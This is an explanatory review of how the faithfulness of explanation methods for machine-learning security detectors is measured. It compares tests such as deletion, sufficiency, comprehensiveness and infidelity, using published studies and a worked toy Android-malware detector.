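# Measuring the fidelity of explanations for security detectors, and what else an evaluation of explainers needs

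## What makes an explanation of a detector's decision faithful?

A security detector is a trained model that classifies a program, a document, a network flow or a piece of source code as malicious, vulnerable or harmless. Most detectors output a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Many are large neural networks, which can be very accurate, but nobody can tell the reason for a verdict by inspecting the network itself. This is a problem for analysts deciding how to respond to an alarm and for developers trying to find out why the detector flagged a harmless file. An explainer is a method that takes a detector and one input and explains the verdict, usually by marking the parts of the input that influenced it most.

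An explanation is faithful when it accurately reflects what the detector computed for a given input. Fidelity, which many papers call "faithfulness", is the degree to which it does so. Fidelity is hard to check because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes validation as an open problem because the conclusions from such tests can vary across tasks and models.

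### What detectors take as input

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four detectors with very different inputs. Drebin+ classifies Android apps from thousands of yes/no features, such as the permissions an app requests, the suspicious functions its code calls and the network addresses it contains. Mimicus+ classifies PDF documents from 135 features of their structure, such as the number of fonts or JavaScript elements. DAMD takes an Android app's raw bytecode, which can contain more than 500,000 low-level instructions. VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code, 50 tokens (names, brackets, operators and so on) at a time.

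Other detectors look for intrusions in network traffic. Their input is often a flow, a summary of one connection between two machines that includes how long it lasted and how many bytes each side sent. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, covers intrusion detection and traffic classification alongside malware and vulnerable code.

The type of input affects how much harm a slightly wrong explanation does. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) compares photographs with binary code. A viewer can still understand an explanation that highlights an orange in a photograph and gets the edges a little wrong, but an analyst shown the wrong byte of a program may seriously misunderstand what the detector responded to.

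### The main families of explainer

Most explanations of detectors are either attributions or rationales. An attribution gives every input feature a number for its importance to the verdict, with negative numbers for features that counted against it. A rationale selects a set of features without giving them numbers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the most common way to get a rationale is to take the k features with the highest attributions.

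The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly. It fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for a score that depends on nothing else. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ (all zeros, for instance) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

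attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, typically in proportion to what each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer, keeping the total the same, until it reaches the input features.

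Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP need access to the network's internals, but LIME, presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs only the outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts of it, records the detector's score for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

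SHAP has the same general design, but *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the weights for the altered copies from game theory. The result approximates each feature's Shapley value, which is the change in the score when that feature joins those already present, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. An exact calculation for d features needs 2ᵈ evaluations, so in practice SHAP uses a sample.

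Guo and colleagues designed LEMNA specifically for security. They argue that security data often violate LIME's assumptions that the detector behaves almost linearly near the input and that features act independently. LEMNA therefore fits a mixture of linear models and adds a penalty term, the fused lasso, which makes it treat neighbouring features as a group.

Some detectors take a program as a graph, for example with blocks of code as nodes and the jumps between them as edges. *GNNExplainer* (2019) describes a method that learns a mask to find the part of the graph and the node features that most influence the prediction. The mask is a set of numbers that strengthen or weaken each edge or node feature. According to *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), a later method, PGExplainer, trains a separate model to predict which edges to mask out.

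Some detectors are also supposed to explain themselves. A short decision tree is the clearest case, because the branches it follows for a given input are the entire computation. It is less certain that larger models explain themselves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, the weights that many language-processing networks assign to different parts of their input. Researchers first treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but several studies then cast doubt on that. Even a simple model can become unreadable if its features lose their names, and Nadeem and colleagues found security studies that had replaced feature names with integers.

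Finally, a language model can write an explanation in ordinary prose. These explanations are easy to read, but they are probably the least closely tied to the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on human-written explanations is not guaranteed to produce faithful ones. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training language models on human feedback could make their explanations of their own answers less faithful. Neither paper studied security detectors, but the concern seems to apply to them too.

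The choice of explainer matters because explainers disagree. When Warnecke and colleagues ran six of them on VulDeePecker, each gave a different list of the top ten features. For one snippet containing a buffer overflow (code that writes past the end of the memory set aside for it), Integrated Gradients highlighted a call to the function wmemset. LIME highlighted a call to memmove and marked wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer can identify which call causes the overflow, but that doesn't show which explanation correctly describes the detector's decision.

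### Fidelity, plausibility and the right evidence

An explanation of a detector's decision is faithful if it matches what the detector computed. Fidelity is easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. It is also easily confused with the quality of the detector, which depends on whether the detector relies on the right things. A perfect explainer would not improve the detector, but it would help people find out whether it relies on the right things.

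An explanation can be faithful and still look wrong, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one verdict listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word strongly predicted atheism in that dataset. The classifier had learned an artefact, a pattern that comes from the data collection rather than the subject. An explanation that listed theological terms instead would have been more plausible but less faithful. Warnecke and colleagues also found artefacts in the data behind all four of their security detectors.

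An explainer can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine one that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions because they would know to trust the model when the explanation looked sensible. Yet the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of fidelity, since people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

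Taking people out of the test still leaves other problems. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the explainer, and side effects of altering the data for the test. They therefore started from axioms, which are rules that any good attribution method should satisfy.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg speak of the model's "reasoning process", whereas Shanklin and colleagues speak of its behaviour for a particular input. The difference matters when two networks give the same output for every input but work differently inside. An axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues requires the same attribution for both networks, but someone who wants to know what happened inside each might reasonably want two different explanations. Most of the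 explainers above treat the detector as a function from inputs to scores, so the behavioural reading is the natural one for them. LRP is an exception, since it can give different attributions for two such networks.

On either reading, fidelity comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so there is nearly always some input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues already asked only for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour close to the input in question.

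### Three meanings of "completeness"

The word "completeness" causes a lot of confusion in this literature, because it has at least three meanings.

An explainer is complete if it returns a usable explanation for every possible input. Warnecke and colleagues proposed completeness as a requirement for security, where an attacker might craft inputs that the explainer can't handle. In their example of a failure, SHAP returned only zeros for a harmless Android app. SHAP fits a linear model to the detector's verdicts on copies of the app with some features switched off. Switching off features rarely makes a harmless app look malicious, so the copies can all get the same verdict, which leaves the linear model no differences to fit.

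The completeness axiom is a rule about arithmetic. It requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of a baseline:

sum of all attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values both satisfy this rule. It is a useful check that the attributions add up correctly, but very different attributions can pass it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, F = x₁ × x₂, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results add up correctly, but they explain different things because each compares the input with a different baseline.

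Attributions can also add up to a classifier's score and still mislead. Bach and colleagues describe a way to divide a simple classifier's score among its features in proportion to the size of each feature's contribution, ignoring its sign. Every feature that gets a share then appears to support the verdict, including those that counted against it.

A set of criteria is complete, in a different sense, if it measures every quality that the explanation's use depends on. Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for explainers, including explainer completeness, but including it doesn't settle whether the six together cover everything an analyst needs. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors also use "completeness" to mean faithfulness.

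### A toy detector with two sufficient reasons

An explanation can also be read in more than one way. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a reader could take a rationale consisting of two features to mean either that the verdict depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. One of these claims can be true while the other is false, and the difference shows up when a model has more than one reason for the same output. In their credit-scoring example, a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place.

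A toy detector with the same structure is small enough to check by hand. It classifies Android apps from five yes/no features:

1. The app sends SMS messages.
2. It reads the phone's identity.
3. It loads code at run time, so that some of its code is absent from the installed file.
4. It contacts a listed address, meaning one on a list of known malicious addresses.
5. It has a launcher icon.

The score is 0.95 if features 1 and 2 are both present, or if features 3 and 4 are both present. Otherwise it is 0.05. The rule is invented, but some of the features resemble real ones. In Drebin+, Warnecke and colleagues found consistently high attributions for the permissions to send SMS messages and to read the phone's state.

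The app to be explained has all five features, so it scores 0.95 and the detector flags it as malicious. Sending SMS messages and reading the phone's identity are together enough for this verdict, and so are loading code at run time and contacting a listed address.

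## How is fidelity measured, and do the measures agree?

In most tests of fidelity, the tester uses the explanation to decide which features of the input to change, runs the detector on the changed input, and checks whether the score moves as it should if the explanation is faithful. The tests differ in what is removed, what replaces it, and which response counts as correct. These differences can reverse the ranking of two explanations, and the toy detector is small enough to show exactly why.

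### The tests introduced with LEMNA

When Guo and colleagues published LEMNA in 2018, they also proposed three tests that other security researchers have since adopted. By 2023, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) could list close variants of all three as the traditional tests in the field. For each input x, the explainer first picks a small set of important features. The tester then builds three altered inputs:

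- For the feature deduction test, the tester removes the selected features from x. If they really drove the verdict, the verdict should change.
- For the feature augmentation test, the tester takes a random input from the opposite class and overwrites its values for the selected features with those from x. The detector should now give this input the same verdict as x.
- For the synthetic test, the tester keeps the selected features of x and gives every other feature a random value. The verdict should stay the same.

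All three tests report a positive classification rate (PCR):

PCR = (altered inputs that get x's original verdict) / (all altered inputs)

A harmless file that is still classified as harmless also counts as "positive", so the word does not refer to malware here. A faithful explainer should have a low PCR on the deduction test and a high PCR on the other two.

Guo and colleagues ran the tests on two kinds of model. One was a neural network that finds where functions begin in compiled code, reading up to 200 bytes at a time. They trained four versions, one for each compiler optimisation level. The other was the PDF malware detector that Warnecke and colleagues later rebuilt as Mimicus+. Their baselines were LIME and random feature selection.

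LEMNA did much better than both. For the function-start models, removing LEMNA's top five bytes out of 200 cut the PCR to 25% or lower, and removing the top 35 cut it almost to zero. Copying five features from one PDF into another of the opposite class changed the verdict in 75% of cases. In the synthetic test, preserving five features kept the original verdict 85% to 90% of the time. LIME did no better than random selection on PDF malware. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sparse features of PDF files, which make the detector's decision boundary too jagged for a linear model to approximate.

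### Descriptive accuracy

Warnecke and colleagues turned the idea behind the deduction test into a curve. Their measure, descriptive accuracy, is the score that remains for the original verdict after the tester removes the k most relevant features:

DAₖ(x) = F(x with its k most relevant features removed)

Here F is the detector's score for its original verdict. The tester repeats the calculation for larger and larger k. A good explanation makes the curve drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, "removing" a feature means setting it to zero. For DAMD it means replacing an instruction with one that does nothing, and for VulDeePecker it means replacing a token with a vector of zeros.

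The areas under the curves were as follows (lower is better):

| Detector | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

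Integrated Gradients has the best result on three detectors and is only 0.003 behind the best method on VulDeePecker. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found features whose removal had much effect on the score.

Surprisingly, Warnecke and colleagues found that LEMNA does worse than LIME on all four detectors, including the PDF detector, where Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than chance. The two studies used nearly the same test on nearly the same detector and reached opposite conclusions. The cause may be the explainers rather than the test, because Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own versions of LIME and LEMNA. For example, their LEMNA combined three linear models, while the original combined six. This alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, since Guo and colleagues found that going from six to four made almost no difference on their function-start model. A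 finding that one explainer is more faithful than another may not hold when the explainers are reimplemented.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The deduction test and descriptive accuracy both depend on removing what the explanation picked out. The opposite experiment, keeping only what it picked out, is just as natural. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the standard pair of definitions to DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed them in 2020 for models that classify text. For a rationale R:

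sufficiency = F(x) − F(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x with R removed)

Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the rationale is kept, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the rationale is removed, so a high value is good. Because both depend on the length of the rationale, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged them over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

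The toy app has both complete pairs of features, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and needs only one of them to score 0.95 instead of 0.05. Here are four possible rationales for its verdict:

| Rationale | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
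| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| {5} | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |

The rationale {1, 2} has perfect sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. Its two features are enough for the verdict, but removing them leaves the app with the other pair, which is also enough. For {1, 3} the results are reversed. It takes one feature from each pair, so removing it breaks both, but it doesn't contain a complete pair.

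Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. {1, 2} shows what would justify the alarm. It is a minimal sufficient explanation, because it guarantees the verdict whatever values the other features take, and dropping either feature would end the guarantee. {1, 3} shows which features to remove from the app to stop the alarm.

The rationale {1, 2, 3, 4} is perfect on both measures, but a reader can't tell from the list that the four features form two separate reasons rather than one reason that needs all four. Long rationales also have an unfair advantage, because a rationale that contains every feature always has a sufficiency of 0.

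Small changes to a measure can also change the results. Sufficiency deletes the features outside the rationale, whereas LEMNA's synthetic test gives them random values. Suppose each of those features is present with probability ½. With the rationale {1, 3}, the verdict then stays the same whenever feature 2 or feature 4 is present, which is 75% of the time. This rationale therefore gets a fairly high PCR despite having the worst possible sufficiency.

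### Fidelity+ and fidelity− for graphs

Researchers who explain detectors that take graphs use nearly the same pair of measures under different names. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, define them for N graphs, where S is the part of graph G that the explanation marks as important:

fidelity+ = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[verdict on G without S = verdict on G]

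fidelity− = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[verdict on S alone = verdict on G]

The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Fidelity+ is therefore the share of verdicts that change when the important part disappears, and it should be high. Fidelity− is the share that change when only the important part remains, and it should be low. They correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, except that they count changed verdicts instead of measuring the fall in the score. (Some papers use the same names for the change in the score.)

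Shokouhinejad and colleagues used these measures to test a new way of explaining a malware detector that combines three graph neural networks. Their method computes each edge's importance under each network, then averages these values, weighted by how much the detector relied on each network. Its explanations had lower fidelity− than explanations of the single networks, but about the same fidelity+. Whether the method is more faithful depends on which of the two measures matters more.

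In *Beyond Fidelity* (2024), a study of detectors for vulnerable code, an explainer that chose parts of the graph at random did well on fidelity− and badly on fidelity+. The study interprets this as a sign that random changes to the input barely affect the detector's score, which makes every explainer look good on fidelity−. Its later discussion relies mainly on fidelity+.

The toy detector shows one way this can happen. If a harmless app contains neither complete pair, deleting features can't complete one, so the detector still labels it harmless whatever the tester removes. Every rationale for that app, including a random one, then has a perfect fidelity− and the worst possible fidelity+. Real detectors are more complicated, but many probably treat "harmless" as a default in a similar way.

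*Beyond Fidelity* also found that the same explainer's scores varied a lot across datasets and detectors. For instance, GNNExplainer had the highest fidelity+ of all the explainers for the vulnerability detector IVDetect, but did less well for another detector, Devign.

### Measures that test the numbers in an attribution

The measures so far use attributions only to choose or rank features. But a reader may well take an attribution of 0.4 to mean twice as much influence as 0.2. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation check the numerical values themselves.

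The Shapley values of the toy app are a good test case because they are easy to work out. If we add the five features one at a time, in any order, to an app with no features, the score rises by 0.90 exactly once, when the first pair is complete. Features 1 to 4 play identical roles, so each completes the first pair in a quarter of all orders and has a Shapley value of 0.90 / 4 = 0.225. The launcher icon has a value of 0. The values add up to 0.90, the difference between the app's score and that of an empty app, as the completeness axiom requires.

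Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues, treats the attribution φ as a prediction. The tester draws a random change I to the input, uses the attribution to predict how far the score will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [F(x) − F(x − I)] )²

The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and sums the results. When the change deletes some yes/no features, φ·I is the sum of their attributions. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

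Now suppose the tester deletes only one of features 1 to 4 in each test. The app always keeps one complete pair, so the score never falls. An attribution that assigns zero to every feature predicts this correctly, so its infidelity is 0, the best possible score. The Shapley values predict a fall of 0.225 each time, so their infidelity is 0.225², or about 0.05. Infidelity therefore ranks the all-zero attribution, which contains no information, as more faithful than the Shapley values.

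The result depends on the choice of changes. If the tester deletes two of the four features at a time, there are six possible pairs. Deleting any of four pairs breaks both reasons and lowers the score by 0.90, while deleting either of the other two leaves it unchanged. The all-zero attribution now has an infidelity of 4 × 0.90² / 6 = 0.54. The Shapley values predict a fall of 0.45 for every pair and are always off by 0.45, which gives an infidelity of about 0.20. The Shapley values now score better than the all-zero attribution under the same formula.

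Faithfulness correlation, which comes from a 2020 paper by Bhatt and colleagues, is more forgiving about scale. The tester repeatedly picks a random set S of n features, replaces them with baseline values, and records two numbers: the fall in the score and the sum of the attributions of the features in S. The result is the correlation between them:

faithfulness correlation = corr( F(x) − F(x with S replaced), Σ φⱼ for j in S )

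A value near 1 is good. Multiplying every attribution by ten does not change the correlation, because it depends only on whether the two numbers rise and fall together.

For the toy app with n = 2, the Shapley values have a faithfulness correlation of about 0.67. If we turn the rationales {1, 2} and {1, 3} into attributions by giving each one's features the value 1 and all others 0, both have a correlation of about 0.27. So {1, 2} does better on sufficiency and {1, 3} does better on comprehensiveness, but they tie on faithfulness correlation. With n = 1, the correlation is undefined because the score never changes.

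### Agreement between a surrogate and the detector

The simple model that LIME or LEMNA fits around an input is often called a surrogate. It makes another kind of test possible, which is to check how well the surrogate imitates the detector. Guo and colleagues did so with the root mean square error over n test inputs:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is the detector's score for input i, and p̂ᵢ is the score from the surrogate fitted around that input. On the function-start models, LIME's error was between 0.15 and 0.18 and LEMNA's was between 0.01 and 0.02. The gap was smaller on PDF malware, where LIME's error was 0.118 and LEMNA's was 0.026.

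This test applies only to explainers that build a surrogate, which excludes gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP. It also compares the two models only at the input itself, where agreement is easy to achieve. For the toy app, a surrogate that ignored every feature and always returned 0.95 would have an error of zero, even though all its coefficients would be zero.

A stricter test would compare the surrogate with the detector on altered copies of the input. LIME fits its linear model by minimising an error of this kind, so a fair test would need copies that LIME did not use for fitting. Even then, a close match would show only that the surrogate predicts the detector's output well on the copies the tester chose to make.

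### Rankings of explainers on real detectors

The toy detector shows that the measures can disagree in principle. Studies of real detectors show that the measures often disagree, and that the disagreements affect which explainer ranks first.

*PhilaeX* (2022) compares the explainer it is named after with another explainer, MPT, on two PDF malware detectors. PhilaeX did clearly better on the deduction test for both detectors, but it fell behind on the augmentation test when around 50 or more features were involved.

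Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, found a complete reversal among three well-known explainers. They trained a neural network to classify intrusion alerts from a university's security operations centre as important or irrelevant, and explained 2,000 of its decisions. Their measures included faithfulness correlation and monotonicity. To measure monotonicity, they added features one at a time and observed how the network's output changed.

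| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Monotonicity (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 59.6% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 73.7% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78.4% |

DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each neuron with its activity for a reference input, came first on both measures. The other three methods ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. Scores also varied a lot around their averages. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation of the faithfulness correlation was 0.38, about twice the mean. Kalakoti and colleagues reasonably recommend DeepLIFT for this detector, but their results don't clearly show whether LIME or Integrated Gradients is better.

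The broadest recent comparison on LEMNA's three tests comes from Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*. They built XSEC, a detector that produces its own explanations, and compared it with nine other methods on five datasets: PDF malware, phishing websites, network intrusions, families of Windows malware, and types of network attack. The winner changed with the test:

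- On the synthetic test, XSEC was best on three datasets (PDF malware, network intrusions and network attacks) and about level with the others on the remaining two.
- On the augmentation test, XSEC was best on network intrusions and competitive elsewhere.
- On the deduction test, the best method was Occlusion, which removes features from the input and records how much the score changes. XSEC was comparable to the other methods.

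Occlusion finds important features by removing them, so it makes sense that it does well on a test that also removes features. An explainer can apparently gain a lot from sharing its method with the test, even when its explanation is empty. If Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the toy app, it attributes zero to every feature, and that same explanation had a perfect infidelity score under single deletions.

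Two of the nine rival methods, a transformer and an image-recognition design called ProtoPNet, are themselves detectors. Their PCRs partly reflect how those networks respond to altered inputs, so a difference between their PCRs and XSEC's may come from the detector as well as the explanation.

### Why a detector that explains itself still needs testing

XSEC's explanation comes from the same parts that produce its verdict, so it might seem not to need these tests. During training, XSEC learns a set of masks, each selecting a few input features, and a prototype for each mask. A prototype is a list of numbers representing a typical pattern for one class. To classify an input, XSEC applies every mask, passes each selection of features through a neural network called an encoder, and measures how similar the output is to that mask's prototype. A final layer turns these similarities into a probability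 for each class.

The explanation then takes the n prototypes of the predicted class with the highest similarities, and adds up their masks:

w = Σ sᵢ mᵢ (over the n most similar prototypes)

Here mᵢ is a mask, sᵢ is the similarity of its prototype, and w holds the importance of every feature.

This leaves out part of the computation. The final layer receives the similarities to all the prototypes, including those of other classes, but the explanation uses only the top n for the predicted class. The masks are also almost entirely zeros and ones, so two features selected by the same mask get equal credit from it, even if the encoder relies heavily on one and hardly at all on the other.

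The experiments confirm that explanations of the same detector can differ in how well they reflect it. Shreekumar and colleagues trained a model with ten prototypes per class and changed only n, so the detector stayed the same throughout. On PDF malware, fidelity was worse on all three tests when n was 1. On phishing websites and Windows malware, it was best when n was 3 and declined for long explanations when n was larger.

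Accuracy did not indicate fidelity either. With 30 prototypes per class instead of ten, accuracy on network intrusions rose from 99.15% to 99.47%, but the explanations did quite poorly on the fidelity tests. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about models that are supposed to explain themselves. XSEC's design ensures that the same model and input always produce the same explanation, but that explanation can still be wrong.

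### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues offer the most systematic account of why measures of fidelity disagree. They argue that each measure combines three choices:

1. The comparisons: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original.
2. The assessment rule: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
3. The aggregation: how the results of all the comparisons combine into one number.

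They write this as a single formula, which they call a faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. The distribution ν supplies the comparisons ω, the rule ℓ assesses each one, and A aggregates the assessments, usually by taking the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form. Four of them are the ones worked through above:

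| Measure | Compared with the original input | Counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall in the score | Mean (of a single comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in the score | Mean (of a single comparison) |
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | A small squared gap between the predicted and actual fall | Mean |
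| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of n features replaced | Larger falls for sets with larger total attributions | Correlation |

They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one case in which the measures put the same two explanations in opposite orders. The rationales {1, 2} and {1, 3} already prove this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove it for infidelity as well, with a model of four features and three candidate attributions. Each of the three measures picks a different winner:

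| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency of top two (low is good) | Comprehensiveness of top two (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The original input has a score of 20. Deleting its features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, which is why the first attribution has a perfect infidelity score. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

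Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity is a shared but incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but accuracy can be checked only for a definite claim, and neither a rationale nor an attribution comes with one. A rationale has the two readings already described, and an attribution can be read as a prediction of changes in the score, a ranking of the features, or only a selection of the top few. On this view there is no single correct measure, so whoever chooses one has to justify it by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

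Shanklin and colleagues take their case study from consumer credit, where US law requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find that the credit setting helps to determine which reference is suitable. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one example in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. A reference close to the approval threshold is therefore easier to justify than an outstanding applicant.

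The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either combined factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the entry for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

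The same approach would work for security detectors, but the answers would depend on the user. A developer trying to stop false alarms about a harmless app needs to know which features change the verdict when removed, which favours comprehensiveness. An analyst who has to justify blocking an app needs evidence that supports the verdict on its own, which favours sufficiency.

### Is disagreement a sign of bad measurement?

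Other researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image explanations and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Azzolin and colleagues go further and question whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks.

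The measures disagree on the toy detector even though every number calculated for it is exact, with no sampling or noise. This supports one of Shanklin and colleagues' points, that disagreement alone can't show that a measure is unreliable.

But their argument is limited because the framework admits only measures that judge an explanation by the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, so it is not very surprising that all the measures in it share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal workings disagrees about what fidelity is, and the eight measures can't represent that view. Shanklin and colleagues also say that how reliably a measure works is a separate question from whether it suits its purpose, so a measure could suit its purpose perfectly and still give bad readings.

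A ranking that changes when the claim stays fixed and only a technical detail varies would be a stronger sign of unreliability. The obvious candidate for such a detail is what the tester substitutes for a deleted feature, such as a zero, a random value or an instruction that does nothing. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether this choice is part of the explanation's claim or only of the measuring procedure. The choice may matter a great deal for security detectors, because a program with pieces missing can be unlike anything in the training data, and the detector's score for it may mean very little.

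## Does deleting features test the explanation or just break the input?

A deletion test counts any fall in the detector's score as evidence for the explanation. But the score can fall either because the removed features supported the verdict or because the altered input is unlike the training data. Detectors are trained on real files, code and traffic, and that training doesn't determine what they should output for a file with parts missing.

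An input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from chemistry, where a model reads molecules as graphs and predicts whether they cause mutations. A group of three atoms, NO₂, largely decides the answer, so a good explanation consists of the group's two edges. To check that these edges are sufficient, the tester has to give the model a graph with only those two edges. That graph is out-of-distribution because it is far smaller than a whole molecule, so a low score for it is weak evidence against the explanation.

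A deletion test needs a comparison with features chosen at random. If the score falls just because something was deleted, deleting other features would have lowered it too, so the fall doesn't show which features mattered. Even a strange response to the altered input is some evidence about fidelity, because the model did compute it, but the explanation is about the verdict on the original input.

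### What deletion does to a program

For security data, deletion can easily produce something that no programmer would write and no computer could run:

| Input | Usual way to delete | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Android app features | Set the feature to zero | The app has no permission to send SMS messages but still contains code that sends them |
| PDF features | Set the feature to zero | The features contradict each other, as in a text document with no fonts |
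| Bytecode | Replace the instruction with a no-op, which does nothing | A later instruction uses a value that nothing has computed |
| Source code | Replace the token with a blank | A function call lacks an argument or a bracket, so the code doesn't compile |
| Program graph | Remove the edge | The program can no longer reach some of its code |

These detectors can process a broken program because they read programs without running them. But broken programs are still a problem, because the detectors learned mostly from working ones.

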